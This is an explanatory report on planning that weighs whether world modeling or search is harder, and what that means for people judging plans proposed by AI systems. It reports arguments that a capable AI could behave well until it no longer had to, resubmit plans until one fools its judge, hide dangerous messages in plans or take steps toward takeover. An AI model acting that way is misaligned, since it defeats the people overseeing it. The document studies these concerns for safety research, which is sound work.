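# Whether world modeling or search is the hard part of planning

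## How planning divides into prediction and search

Before acting, a planner considers several courses of action, predicts what each would lead to, and chooses one whose predicted result looks good. Most of the technical work on planning comes from control engineering, which steers machines and industrial plants, and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns to act from rewards. Both fields separate predicting consequences from searching for a good option among the many available. Researchers disagree about which is harder. The answer also matters to anyone who has to approve someone else's plan, because it affects whether checking the plan will be much easier than making it was.

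### The parts of a planner

Every planner, human or machine, needs a *world model*, which is whatever it uses to predict what follows from an action in a given situation. This can be a set of equations, a simulator, a neural network trained on recorded data, or an experienced manager's sense of how suppliers react to a late order. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics of an environment. Access is reversible when the planner can try an action, look at the result, then go back to the starting point and try something else, whereas in the real world it has to carry on from wherever the first action left it.

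The *objective* is the rule that scores a predicted outcome. In reinforcement learning it is called the reward function. Moerland and colleagues count it as technically part of the model, though usually an easier part to learn because it outputs a single number. This report treats it separately because two people can agree about what a plan will do and still disagree about whether they want that outcome.

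*Search* means generating candidate plans and comparing them to find one that scores well. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey, likewise distinguishes a world model from the planner that queries it, although some researchers doubt that the distinction holds in systems that learn prediction and search together.

The rest of this section uses the example of a cart rolling at 1 meter per second toward a charging dock 54 centimeters away. Its brake has ten settings, from none to full, and the planner picks a setting every fifth of a second for six steps. Those six steps are the *planning horizon*, the number of steps ahead that the planner predicts. The objective is to stop within 10 centimeters of the dock without touching it. The world model takes a position, a speed and a brake setting, and returns the position and speed a fifth of a second later.

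### One cycle of model-predictive control

*Model-predictive control* (MPC) means planning a short way ahead with a model, carrying out the first action, then planning again from what the sensors report. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook from Stanford, trace it to chemical engineering in the 1970s. Chemical plants had hard limits on quantities such as temperature, which engineers could write straight into the planning problem, and they changed slowly enough for the computers of the day to keep up. Robots now run the same loop tens or hundreds of times a second. For the cart, one cycle goes like this:

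1. The controller measures the cart's position and speed.
2. It proposes a batch of candidate plans, each a list of six brake settings.
3. It makes a *rollout* of each plan, running it forward inside the world model. The measured state and the first setting go in, a predicted state comes out, and that state goes back in with the second setting, and so on to the sixth.
4. It applies the objective to each rollout and gets a score for each plan.
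5. It keeps the plan with the best score.
6. It sends the first setting of that plan to the brake and drops the other five, or keeps them as a starting guess for the next batch.
7. A fifth of a second later it measures again and returns to the second step.

Gammelli and colleagues point out that dropping five-sixths of a finished plan lets new measurements into the process. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018), which runs the loop with a learned model, adds that replanning from fresh observations keeps the model's errors from accumulating.

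The second step doesn't specify where the candidate plans come from. The simplest method is random shooting, in which the controller draws plans at random and keeps the best. Evaluating K plans of N steps takes K × N calls to the model, and if a fraction r of the draws would be good enough, K independent draws miss all of them with probability (1 − r)^K (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, lecture notes). When r is tiny, drawing from a distribution that favors good plans is more effective than adding draws.

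The *cross-entropy method* changes where it samples plans as it goes. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2024) traces it to work by Rubinstein in 1997. Suppose the brake takes any pressure, not just ten settings. The controller starts with a bell curve over pressures for each of the six steps, draws 500 plans, for example, and keeps the 50 that score best. For each step, the average pressure in those 50 plans becomes the center of the new bell curve, and the spread of the pressures becomes its width. The controller then draws another 500 plans. After a few rounds, the draws cluster around plans that score well. They can also cluster too soon around a mediocre plan from the first batch, so Lee recommends setting a minimum width.

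*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) replaced the random shooting used in *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) with the cross-entropy method, because that method draws samples near earlier ones that earned a high reward. The search still takes a lot of computation. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) criticizes the method for ignoring gradients, which many learned models can supply and which show what small change to each action would raise the score.

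These methods solve the problem again at every step. The alternative is to compute a *policy* in advance, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation rather than a fixed list of actions. For the cart, it would be a function from position and speed to a brake setting. Lee describes learned policies as shifting computation from the moment of control to training, after which one pass through a neural network yields the action. But Gammelli and colleagues note that computing the best policy quickly becomes intractable even for systems of moderate size, which is a large part of the case for MPC.

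A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well things will go from a situation onward, which a planner can use in place of further lookahead. Write v(s) for the best total reward obtainable from situation s, where s includes the number of steps left. If nothing happens by chance, it obeys a relation that carries the name of Richard Bellman, who developed the theory in the 1950s:

v(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + v(s′)

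Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the situation that the action leads to. A planner with an exact v needs to look only one step ahead. It tries each brake setting once, adds the immediate reward to the value of the resulting situation, and picks the setting with the largest sum.

### A million plans and one judge

Ten settings at each of six steps make 10^6, or 1,000,000, possible plans. Rolling out each plan separately takes six model calls, so the plan's author needs 6,000,000 calls to try them all. The author then gives the best plan to a *judge*, the person or system that decides whether a plan is good enough to carry out. The judge has the same world model and makes a single rollout, which takes six calls. With a seventh step, the author would need 70,000,000 calls and the judge would need seven.

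The million-to-one ratio applies to search with no structure to exploit and no experience to draw on, and planners rarely need that many calls. Plans that begin alike share the start of their rollouts, and computing each shared stretch once brings the total down to 1,111,110 calls. If a good plan is enough, a planner can try a thousand random plans with 6,000 calls. These will miss the single best plan 99.9 percent of the time, but will almost certainly include one from the best hundredth. An exact value function cuts the work to 60 calls, ten for each step, plus whatever it took to learn the function. A sensible engineer would not enumerate braking plans at all. Lee writes a similar braking problem, with acceleration free to take any value within limits, as a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers can handle without trying plans one by one.

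With six calls, the judge can check whether the plan meets a given standard, but not whether a better plan exists. To establish that, the judge would have to search as well, or ask for a proof. If the cart's motion involves chance, a single rollout is only one draw from many possible outcomes, so the judge has to average over several. The standard error of that average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. But the author needs the same multiple of rollouts for every candidate, so the ratio of the author's work to the judge's doesn't change.

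The saving depends much more on the author and the judge sharing a model. Suppose the cart's brakes have worn, so that full braking now slows it by 1 meter per second every second, instead of the 2 given in the manufacturer's manual. The author's model has the right figure because it was fitted to last week's runs, but the judge's model uses the manual's figure. A cart with speed v and deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so at 1 meter per second it needs 50 centimeters with the worn brakes and 25 with new ones.

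The author proposes full braking from the first step, which would stop the real cart 4 centimeters short of the dock. In the judge's rollout the cart stops 29 centimeters short, and the judge rejects the plan. Someone else proposes coasting for one step and then braking fully. In the judge's rollout of this plan the cart stops 9 centimeters short, which is within the limit, and the judge approves it. The real cart hits the dock at about 0.57 meters per second.

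Each wrong verdict took six model calls, and six million more would not have corrected either one. A judge who searched every plan using the manual's figure would only have found the best plans for a cart with new brakes. Replanning also comes too late. After the coasting step and one step of braking, the controller measures a speed of 0.8 meters per second, but its model predicted 0.6. By then 16 centimeters remain, and the cart needs 32 to stop. Lee remarks about a similar case that replanning cannot create braking power that the machine lacks.

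### Two meanings of "hard"

A task can be hard because the planner lacks computation or because it lacks knowledge or data. In the first case, the planner already has the information it needs to work out the answer, but not enough time or processing power. The million plans are an example, and a faster machine or a better search method helps. The worn brakes are an example of the second case. One test stop would have revealed the problem, which the planner could not have found by calculating from the manual's figure.

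Search is roughly a matter of computation and prediction a matter of knowledge, but prediction can also be limited by computation. Lee describes a walking controller for a humanoid robot whose designers knew the equations of motion well enough. But to finish in time, they enforced the joint torque limits and part of the equations only for the first two stages of the horizon. When a single model call is slow, even one rollout takes a long time, so judging a plan looks less easy. Search can also be limited by a lack of knowledge. An experienced planner has a good idea of which plans are worth trying, and a learned value function stores much the same kind of knowledge.

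Chua and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about the next state. The first comes from a shortage of data and would disappear with unlimited data. The second comes from randomness in the system itself, as in a fair coin toss, and remains however much data one collects. To track the first kind, they trained five neural networks on different resamplings of the same data and treated disagreement among them as a sign that data was thin. When a plan is judged, its author can know more than the judge only about the first kind.

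Researchers can separate the computational difficulty of planning from the difficulty of knowing the environment by giving the planner the *true model*, meaning the environment's real dynamics or its simulator, instead of a learned world model. This removes ignorance of the dynamics as a source of difficulty, so what remains is mostly computational. Moerland and colleagues observe that researchers using a learned model have to account for model uncertainty, which those using a known model can ignore.

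### What a judge has to know

Suppose a plan's author and a judge share an objective but use different world models. The claim under examination is that the judge can reliably tell which plans are good enough only if the judge's model is at least as accurate as the author's about what those plans would lead to. If the claim holds, judging still takes only six model calls, but the judge must first acquire a model as good as the author's, and that may be the hard part.

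Predicting as well as the author is a stronger requirement than predicting well enough to decide. A verdict depends only on which side of the pass mark a plan falls. If S is the plan's true score, Ŝ the score that the judge predicts and c the pass mark, the judge reaches the right verdict whenever

|Ŝ − S| < |S − c|

that is, whenever the error is smaller than the plan's margin. The cart shows how much room this can leave. Any estimate of full braking between 0.93 and 1.13 meters per second squared gives the right verdict on both plans, so a judge who is 5 percent off in either direction loses nothing to an author who has the figure exactly right. The manual's figure of 2 is far outside that range. Chu and colleagues take a similar view when they measure the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables. How much accuracy real judges need is a question for evidence, and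 a plan that passes or fails by a hair will need more of it than one that passes easily.

The author could also tell the judge that the brakes have worn. The judge can check that report with one test stop of the cart. Other reports take far more work to check, or come from an author whom the judge has reason to distrust.

That last possibility is why the question matters for AI. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler argues that people should not hand large tasks to a single opaque system that both plans and acts. In his scheme, generative models propose many different plans on request, separate critics compare them and help people choose, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and schedules. Most proposals are discarded, so the scheme works well only if the critics and the people choosing can tell good plans from bad ones.

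Drexler says that he is dividing roles, not levels of competence, and that a highly capable model could fill any of them. A critic with as good a world model as the proposer meets even the strong form of the claim and can get the full saving. But the people who direct the process may have to choose between plans, or between critics who disagree, with a weaker world model than any of the machines. He suggests that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. This seems sensible, though it will also reject some good plans whose merits the judge cannot see, as the cart's judge rejected early braking. The small steps are a second safeguard, much like replanning in MPC, provided that the first few expose the mistake while it is still possible to stop.

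## The case that prediction is the hard part

Drexler's scheme works only if critics, and the people they advise, can recognize good plans that they couldn't have made themselves. Some researchers doubt it, because a judge has to predict too. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. Judging a plan means predicting what it would lead to.
2. A judge who predicts worse than the plan's author will miss some of what the author foresaw.
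3. In open-ended matters, such as running a company or developing a drug, good prediction is scarce and search is cheap.
4. What the judge misses often decides whether the plan is good, so a reliable judge has to predict as well as the author.

If all of this holds, judging a plan takes little less work than making one. Anyone with the author's world model could have found a similar plan with little effort, and anyone without it can't tell whether the plan is any good. This conclusion depends on search being easy. If search is hard, a judge with the same world model as the author still saves the work of generating and comparing plans.

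The best-known people on this side each defend only part of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that judging a plan requires prediction and that weaker predictors miss what matters, at least when the plan's author is an AI far more capable than its judges. John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disputes the rule of thumb that checking is easier than doing, which people usually cite to dismiss the argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks good prediction is the main thing machines lack.

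### Why checking seems easier than doing

Testing a password takes a moment, but guessing one may take centuries. Computer scientists formalize this difference with two classes of problems. Roughly, P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly.

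In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one comes from a biased sample. A problem is in NP only if its solutions are easy to check. The P ≠ NP conjecture therefore compares checking with finding only where checking is already easy, and it has no bearing on problems outside NP.

He offers a counterexample. Writing a computer program that eventually halts is easy, since one line that prints a word is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

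A program is much like a plan, and running it is much like a rollout. The judge has the true model, since the rules of the programming language fix exactly what each step does. If the program halts, a patient judge will eventually see it halt. But if it is still running after a billion steps, the judge has learned only that it doesn't halt within a billion steps. So the example shows that a judge who knows the rules perfectly can still fail to predict the outcome when the question has no time limit. It doesn't support the idea that judges fail through ignorance, as the cart's judge did with the worn brakes. It also doesn't apply when there is a deadline, because the judge can find out whether a program halts within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

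Commenters on the post also objected that Wentworth compares writing one program with judging all of them. A fair comparison would set judging every program against producing every program that halts, which is also impossible. The trivial programs that make his writing task easy are also easy to judge, because a reader can see at a glance that a program with no loops or recursion must halt.

One commenter suggested a better example, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. An author can pick 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,051. A judge who sees only 8,051 and tries one prime after another needs 23 divisions to find a factor. For 600-digit numbers, the author's job is still easy, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find a factor in a practical amount of time.

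The author's advantage here is knowing the two factors, and the author can give them to the judge. The judge then only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime. Several commenters concluded that a judge should demand a proof with the solution and send back anything whose proof is too hard to follow. One of them pointed out that if the judge may choose what counts as a proof, checking never has to be harder than generating, because the judge can always ignore the proof and rerun the author's procedure. That is correct, but in planning it means running the author's world model, which is what a judge needs according to the argument.

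Demanding proof helps more when what the author knows is easy to check. One test stop can confirm a report of worn brakes, but an executive whose plan rests on a feeling that a competitor won't cut prices has no comparable evidence to offer.

Some questions about plans also have answers that are harder to check than a proposed factorization. Another commenter gave the example of whether a plan contains no hidden, dangerous message. Anyone who finds such a message can point to it, but if there isn't one, there is nothing to point to. The same commenter thought it might be harder still to decide whether a series of actions is the first half of a bid to take over the world, and compared this to working out who wins a board game from a given position. The judge has to consider what the plan's author could do next, how others could respond, and so on. That takes search as well as prediction, so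 a judge with a perfect model could still have a lot of searching to do.

### Sending the plan back

The longest exchange under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* began with a commenter who thought that most people's intuitions come from everyday life more than from NP. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter argued that the halting example shows only that borderline cases are hard to judge, and compared it to judging whether a pile of sand is more than 6 inches tall. Anyone can meet that standard by making a 12-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a ruling on what "tall" means, but the judge can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, if someone submits a program that halts only if it finds a contradiction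 in standard arithmetic, the judge can ask for a different program.

Suppose the judge's ruler can be off by up to half an inch in either direction, and the judge accepts only piles that measure at least 6.5 inches. The judge will then reject every pile under 6 inches and accept every pile of 7 inches or more. Some piles between 6 and 7 inches will be wrongly rejected, but this matters little when the author can easily build to 12. A crude instrument is good enough as long as the judge knows how large its error can be. The judge of the braking plans didn't know that the manual's figure was wrong, so the judge had no reason to leave a margin.

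The counter-reply was that asking again fails when the author works against the judge. After a refusal, a dishonest builder looks for a pile that the ruler overstates instead of building a taller one, as an honest builder would, and each refusal is another chance to find one. If a bad plan has a 1 percent chance of fooling the judge, and the chances are independent, an author who submits a hundred of them has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The judge's method therefore has to work for every plan the author might come up with. On this view, reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch everything, and almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty.

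The first commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching misbehavior. Whether that chance is enough depends on the stakes. A one-in-ten chance of exposure may deter an accountant who would go to prison, but it is much less useful to a judge whose first wrong approval can't be undone.

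The two sides then turned to software security. A defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place, so confirming that a program is secure can be harder than writing a secure one. But a flaw is usually quick to confirm once found, so the defender can get help from AI systems that hunt for flaws. The first commenter asked for an example of a flaw that remains hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. The commenter reported finding none among some results of the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave, because laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly when shown them. The other side replied that nobody would report a flaw that nobody can recognize, so the lack of examples is weak evidence. The first commenter suggested looking for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then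 a hundred, to see whether the series continues.

This seems the more productive approach, and the evidence from the contest favors the optimist, with two limits. First, a third commenter observed that confirming a flaw is different from confirming that no flaws remain, so a judge who fixes each reported problem still doesn't know when to stop. Second, software has an advantage that many plans lack. If the judge can't follow a critic's reasoning, the critic can show that the flaw is real by attacking the program. But a critic's objection that entering a new market will provoke a price war is itself a prediction, and the judge has to evaluate it with the same limited world model used to evaluate the plan.

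Even Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic than Wentworth about checking, worries about hostile authors. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth attributes their disagreement mainly to Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify, and compares that belief with his own experience of the goods in his house.

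### Plans that depend on unknown facts

Yudkowsky makes a version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to be lethal. He considers plans that would prevent anyone from ever building an AI that kills everyone. People can't carry out such a plan today, so he infers that an AI could do so only by figuring out things about the world that people don't know, at minimum that a particular series of actions leads to the desired result. Because those actions would take effect through a world that people only partly understand, people couldn't work out all the results using only their own knowledge. He concludes that no plan could be both powerful enough to help and simple enough for people to check.

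The conclusion follows only if the author's extra knowledge is about how the world responds to actions. An author can also know something the judge doesn't simply by having searched longer. For example, someone who knows a password knows which series of actions opens the lock, and the lock's owner can check that claim in a second.

In Yudkowsky's air conditioner example, someone in the thirteenth century who saw the machine's design would not understand why cold air comes out, even if the drawing were complete and correct. They could identify the pump, the coiled tubes and the valve, but they wouldn't know how a fluid's boiling point changes with pressure, which lets the machine absorb heat in one place and release it in another. More time to think about the drawing wouldn't help much, because they lack a fact about nature. The cart's judge had a smaller version of the same problem, with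 one wrong number rather than a whole missing branch of physics.

However, the medieval judge could switch the machine on to see what it does. A test can replace a prediction, which weakens the premise that judging a plan means predicting its consequences. People also approve plans on other grounds. For example, a patient agrees to an operation because of the surgeon's record, usually with only a vague idea of what the surgeon will do.

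In the MIRI list, Yudkowsky says that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first critical try, since a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out a solution within a hundred years. An AI's record of good behavior may not help either, because an AI that understood its situation could behave well until it no longer had to. His argument is therefore much stronger for irreversible plans than for plans that people can first try on a small scale.

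Small trials can miss long-term effects, though. An hour's test of an early air conditioner would have shown that it cooled the room, but not that the refrigerants in many such machines could damage the ozone layer. Chemists worked that out in 1974, after decades of use.

Yudkowsky had made a similar case in 2012 against Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had proposed AI that works like Google Maps, showing people a plan and leaving the decision to them. Yudkowsky replied that people often couldn't evaluate what such a system showed them. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move, for example, is a tree of billions of possible continuations. And if the system produced a DNA sequence for a protein that was supposed to cure cancer, people couldn't verify for themselves even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape.

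These two cases are hard for different reasons. A chess player knows all the rules but can't go through that many positions. The protein case was hard because scientists in 2012 had no reliable general method for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. They now have AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind that often predicts such shapes accurately. A judge today could use it to check the claim about folding without understanding how it works, and could have some confidence in the answer because researchers have compared its predictions with many shapes measured in the laboratory. Finding out whether the protein cures cancer would still take clinical trials. But the example shows that a judge can sometimes use an existing world model instead of developing one.

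Yudkowsky acknowledges that search can be hard, and in the same reply to Karnofsky he gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. Anyone can calculate exactly what a series of turns will do to the cube, yet it took researchers decades to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. In 2022 he added that a powerful AI searches options that people would never think of. This makes its proposals hard to anticipate. The AI's wider search matters less to someone judging a finished plan, who needs to consider the discarded options only if the question is whether the plan is the best available.

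### LeCun and the shortage of good world models

LeCun comes closest to defending the premise that prediction is scarce. In a 2022 position paper, written when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he proposed a design for machines that plan much as MPC does with a learned model. He wrote that designing and training the world model was arguably the main obstacle to progress in AI over the coming decades. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models.

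He argues that part of the difficulty is deciding what to predict. A model that tries to forecast every pixel of a video spends much of its capacity on details, such as the movement of leaves, that no planner needs and nobody could predict. He proposes that machines instead learn a simplified description of each situation that leaves out such details, and predict how that description will change.

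His claim is about which part of a machine engineers don't yet know how to build. It leaves open how well somebody must predict in order to judge a plan. Judges could even benefit if he is right, because a world model that took ten years and a billion dollars to develop may cost almost nothing to copy. If the plan's author can give the judge a copy, and the judge has reason to trust it, judging the plan is easy again, however hard the model was to build. An author whose knowledge is spread through a large neural network, or through thirty years of experience in an industry, can't hand it over so easily.

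LeCun doesn't treat search as a solved problem either. His list of open challenges includes planning at several levels of detail, for example from the decision to travel to another city down to the movements needed to leave the room. None of these three writers really argues that search is easy in open-ended matters, and that claim has less support than the claim that good predictions are scarce.

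### Matching the author or clearing a threshold

The weakest premise is that a judge has to predict as well as the author. A worse predictor misses things, but the cart's judge could have been 5 percent off and still reached the right verdicts.

Yudkowsky writes of people being unable to figure out all the results of a plan, but a judge rarely needs to know all of them. Someone approving a bridge doesn't have to predict how it will affect traffic on every nearby street. Requiring the judge to know every result is more reasonable when the judge has to rule out catastrophe, because any overlooked result could be catastrophic. The judge then faces the same problem as the reader who has to confirm that a plan contains no hidden message.

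A judge who predicts poorly can still avoid approving bad plans by refusing every plan that is hard to follow, but this rules out good plans too. Christiano gave an example in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI wants to design a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies it with a physics argument that nobody can understand. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up many things the AI could have done for them. The wider the gap between author and judge, the more good plans such a judge will refuse.

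Allowing only options that are easy to check sometimes sacrifices little. As one of Wentworth's commenters pointed out, most websites don't let users submit raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to confirm that a given piece is harmless. They accept a simpler notation instead, which makes harmful content much easier to keep out. Users lose some freedom in how their comments look, but few mind. It would be harder for a hospital or a finance ministry to find a simple notation that excluded dangerous plans but could still express the best ones.

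## The case that search is the hard part

A judge who rejects every plan that is hard to follow will reject some good ones. People who are more optimistic about judging think the loss is small, because they expect a judge to be able to follow many plans that the judge could never have produced. Their view depends on search being so hard that a judge, who doesn't have to search, avoids most of the work of planning.

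### "Easier than making" and "easy"

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* who shares Christiano's view objected that Wentworth had attacked the wrong claim. Wentworth had argued that checking work is often not easy, but Christiano and the commenter hold only that it is easier than producing the work. An engineering firm might need six months to check a bridge design, which is a lot of work but much less than the five years spent designing it.

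Wentworth's evidence was that household goods can be bad in ways their owners never notice. The commenter thought a refrigerator's hidden flaws mattered only if Wentworth also believed that building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter could tell that a bottle was watertight and that a pepper grinder worked without knowing how to make either.

Wentworth replied that his neck had become sore many times over the years because a chair, desk and screen put his head at an awkward angle. He adjusted to the angle without noticing, the pain came much later, and finding the cause took some thought. He concluded that people can easily outsource whatever is easy to check, but that this rarely covers everything they care about. With AI, he thinks, it doesn't even cover everything they need to survive. The other commenter answered that being able to check some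 properties still helps, since the danger would be greater if those were hard to check too.

The sore neck doesn't refute the comparative claim, because someone who built the chair at home could easily have made the same mistake. But the claim helps only in deciding whether to delegate a task or do it oneself. A judge who can also decide not to carry out a plan needs to know whether the plan is good enough, and knowing that writing a better one would have been harder still is little help.

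Christiano's defender also said that the ease of checking matters little to whether people should hand AI safety research to AI systems. Suppose people first have to ensure the safety of systems twice as capable as humans, and later of systems four times as capable. If they succeed at the first task, those systems can help with the second. If they fail, more research by humans alone probably won't change much. However, people still have to check whether they succeeded.

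Another commenter questioned whether complexity theory has anything to do with refrigerators. The theory deals with tasks that someone has written down exactly, such as counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Nobody knows a quick way to check a proposed count, though a short program can find the answer by trying every possibility, given enough time. But nobody can write even a hopelessly slow program that finds the best refrigerator by a particular person's own long-term values. A buyer who could write down a formula that quickly scored each refrigerator could easily choose the best by scoring every one on sale.

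This objection counts against both sides. The buyer has no world model or objective that anyone could write down, and the halting problem and the P ≠ NP conjecture have little bearing on how hard it is to judge a purchase without them. The formal results later in this section apply only once someone has supplied a model and an objective.

### Wei's conditions for easy checking

Some tasks come with a clear test. In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of how widely the difficulty of checking varies. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. A diet of only bison and broccoli takes seconds to propose, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits most people.

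Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are.

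He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable task that meets all five. His main example is Google's AlphaEvolve, which he describes as a sophisticated form of guessing and checking. It can work on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, so nearly all the difficulty is in the search.

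The conditions describe what a search program needs from its judge, since the program may call on the judge thousands of times. The law is little help with the diet, which fails the second condition because nobody can predict its effects on health well enough to replace a trial. With an accurate model of human metabolism, a judge could check the diet in seconds. So how easy a task is to verify depends partly on which world models people already have.

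Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. A teacher with an answer key can mark a mathematics problem quickly, and a programmer with a good set of tests doesn't have to read code line by line. The equivalent for plans would be a trustworthy simulator, and building one may be the hard part. Wei also says that any layperson can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can tell whether the photos load, but won't notice that the site is leaking private messages, which is the sort of flaw Wentworth had in mind.

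### Few rules and a great deal of computation

Yoshua Bengio and Edward Hu argue in their 2023 essay *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML* that even a tiny world model can take a lot of computation to use. They divide reasoning into knowledge, held in a world model, and inference, which finds answers that fit the knowledge. Their example is the board game Go, which has a few simple rules but takes a very large neural network to play at a champion's level.

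They think the two parts should differ in size because different things limit them. The world model has to be learned from observations. If it is too large for the data, it will fit chance patterns and fail in new situations, so it should contain only what it needs to explain the observations. The other part, which they call the inference machine, can learn from questions put to the world model. Computers can generate as many of these questions as time allows, so even a huge network won't run out of training examples. The network gradually learns to quickly give the answers a slow search would have found, as a scientist gets faster at hard problems after years of practice.

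In their view, a weakness of large language models is that one network serves as both the world model and the inference machine. They propose separating the two and training a large inference machine to agree with a compact world model. They don't claim that world models are easy to get, and much of the essay is about what a good one would need, including ways to represent cause and effect and its own uncertainty.

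Go is a favorable example because people designed it to have few rules. A useful model of a hospital or a national economy may not be compact. Go also shows that a move that takes a lot of computation to find can take a lot to check, because judging a single move requires searching through the possible replies, as with the chess computer's pawn move. Checking takes less computation than searching when the author can hand over a complete plan for the judge to run through the model.

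### Finding a plan when everything is known

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) analyzes that case in a simple format. A situation is a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which make some facts true or false. The planner knows the starting situation completely, and nothing happens by chance. Checking a plan means going through it one action at a time, confirming the preconditions and updating the facts. This takes time proportional to the length of the plan.

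Deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most experts think PSPACE-complete problems are harder than any in NP, but nobody has proved even that they are harder than those in P. Bylander showed that deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

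Much of this difficulty comes from extremely long plans. For example, sixty lamps might stand in a row, all off, each with its own switch. A switch turns its lamp on only if every lamp to the right is already on, and it then turns all of those off. The goal is to have all sixty on. The lamps count upward in binary, so the plan takes 2^60 − 1 steps, a little over a quintillion. Only one switch works at any moment, so there are no alternatives to search through. But the time needed to check a plan grows in proportion to its length, so checking this one at a billion steps a second would take about 37 years.

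Bylander's proof that the problem is in PSPACE relies on a method that needs little memory but can take a very long time. To find out whether a plan of N steps leads from one situation to another, the computer tries every possible halfway situation and checks each half the same way, splitting it into smaller and smaller parts. For the lamps, it never has to remember more than about sixty situations at once, but it tries an enormous number of combinations.

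A fairer comparison of checking plans with finding them leaves out plans too long to write down. Haslum and Jonsson (1999), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, note that if the plan's length can grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size, deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete. This supports the search view, because any proposed plan can be checked quickly, but if P and NP differ, no method can find one quickly in every case.

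"In every case" matters because these results are about the hardest problems that the format allows. Bylander set aside methods that solve most problems but not all. He also identified kinds of planning that are always easy, including one in which every action has a single effect and requires only that certain facts be true, never that they be false. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks is of this kind, and a planner can solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up. But finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as anything in NP. So accepting any plan that works, instead of requiring the shortest, can remove nearly all the difficulty of search.

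Researchers still don't fully know which planning problems are easy and which are hard. Planning is NP-hard when each action has only one precondition and one effect, but *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody knows whether it is NP-complete. It would be NP-complete if every solvable problem of this kind had a reasonably short plan.

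### Perfect simulators and sufficient data

Random outcomes make search take more computation, even for a planner with a perfect simulator. In 2002 Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published *sparse sampling*, a method that needs only a simulator that takes a situation and an action and returns a randomly drawn next situation. At each step, the planner tries every action several times, then repeats this from every resulting situation up to the planning horizon. With A actions, C draws for each and a horizon of H steps, this takes about (A × C)^H calls to the simulator.

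Sparse sampling finds a nearly optimal action, and the number of calls it makes to the model doesn't depend on how many situations are possible. But that number grows exponentially with how many steps ahead the planner looks. If the cart's brakes gripped a little differently each time, and the planner drew ten outcomes for each of the ten settings, looking six steps ahead would take about a trillion calls. When each setting always had the same outcome, sharing the early parts of plans reduced the number to 1,111,110. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) reports that on a small test problem with five actions, sparse sampling needs at least eight billion draws, and the paper's own method needs about a tenth as many.

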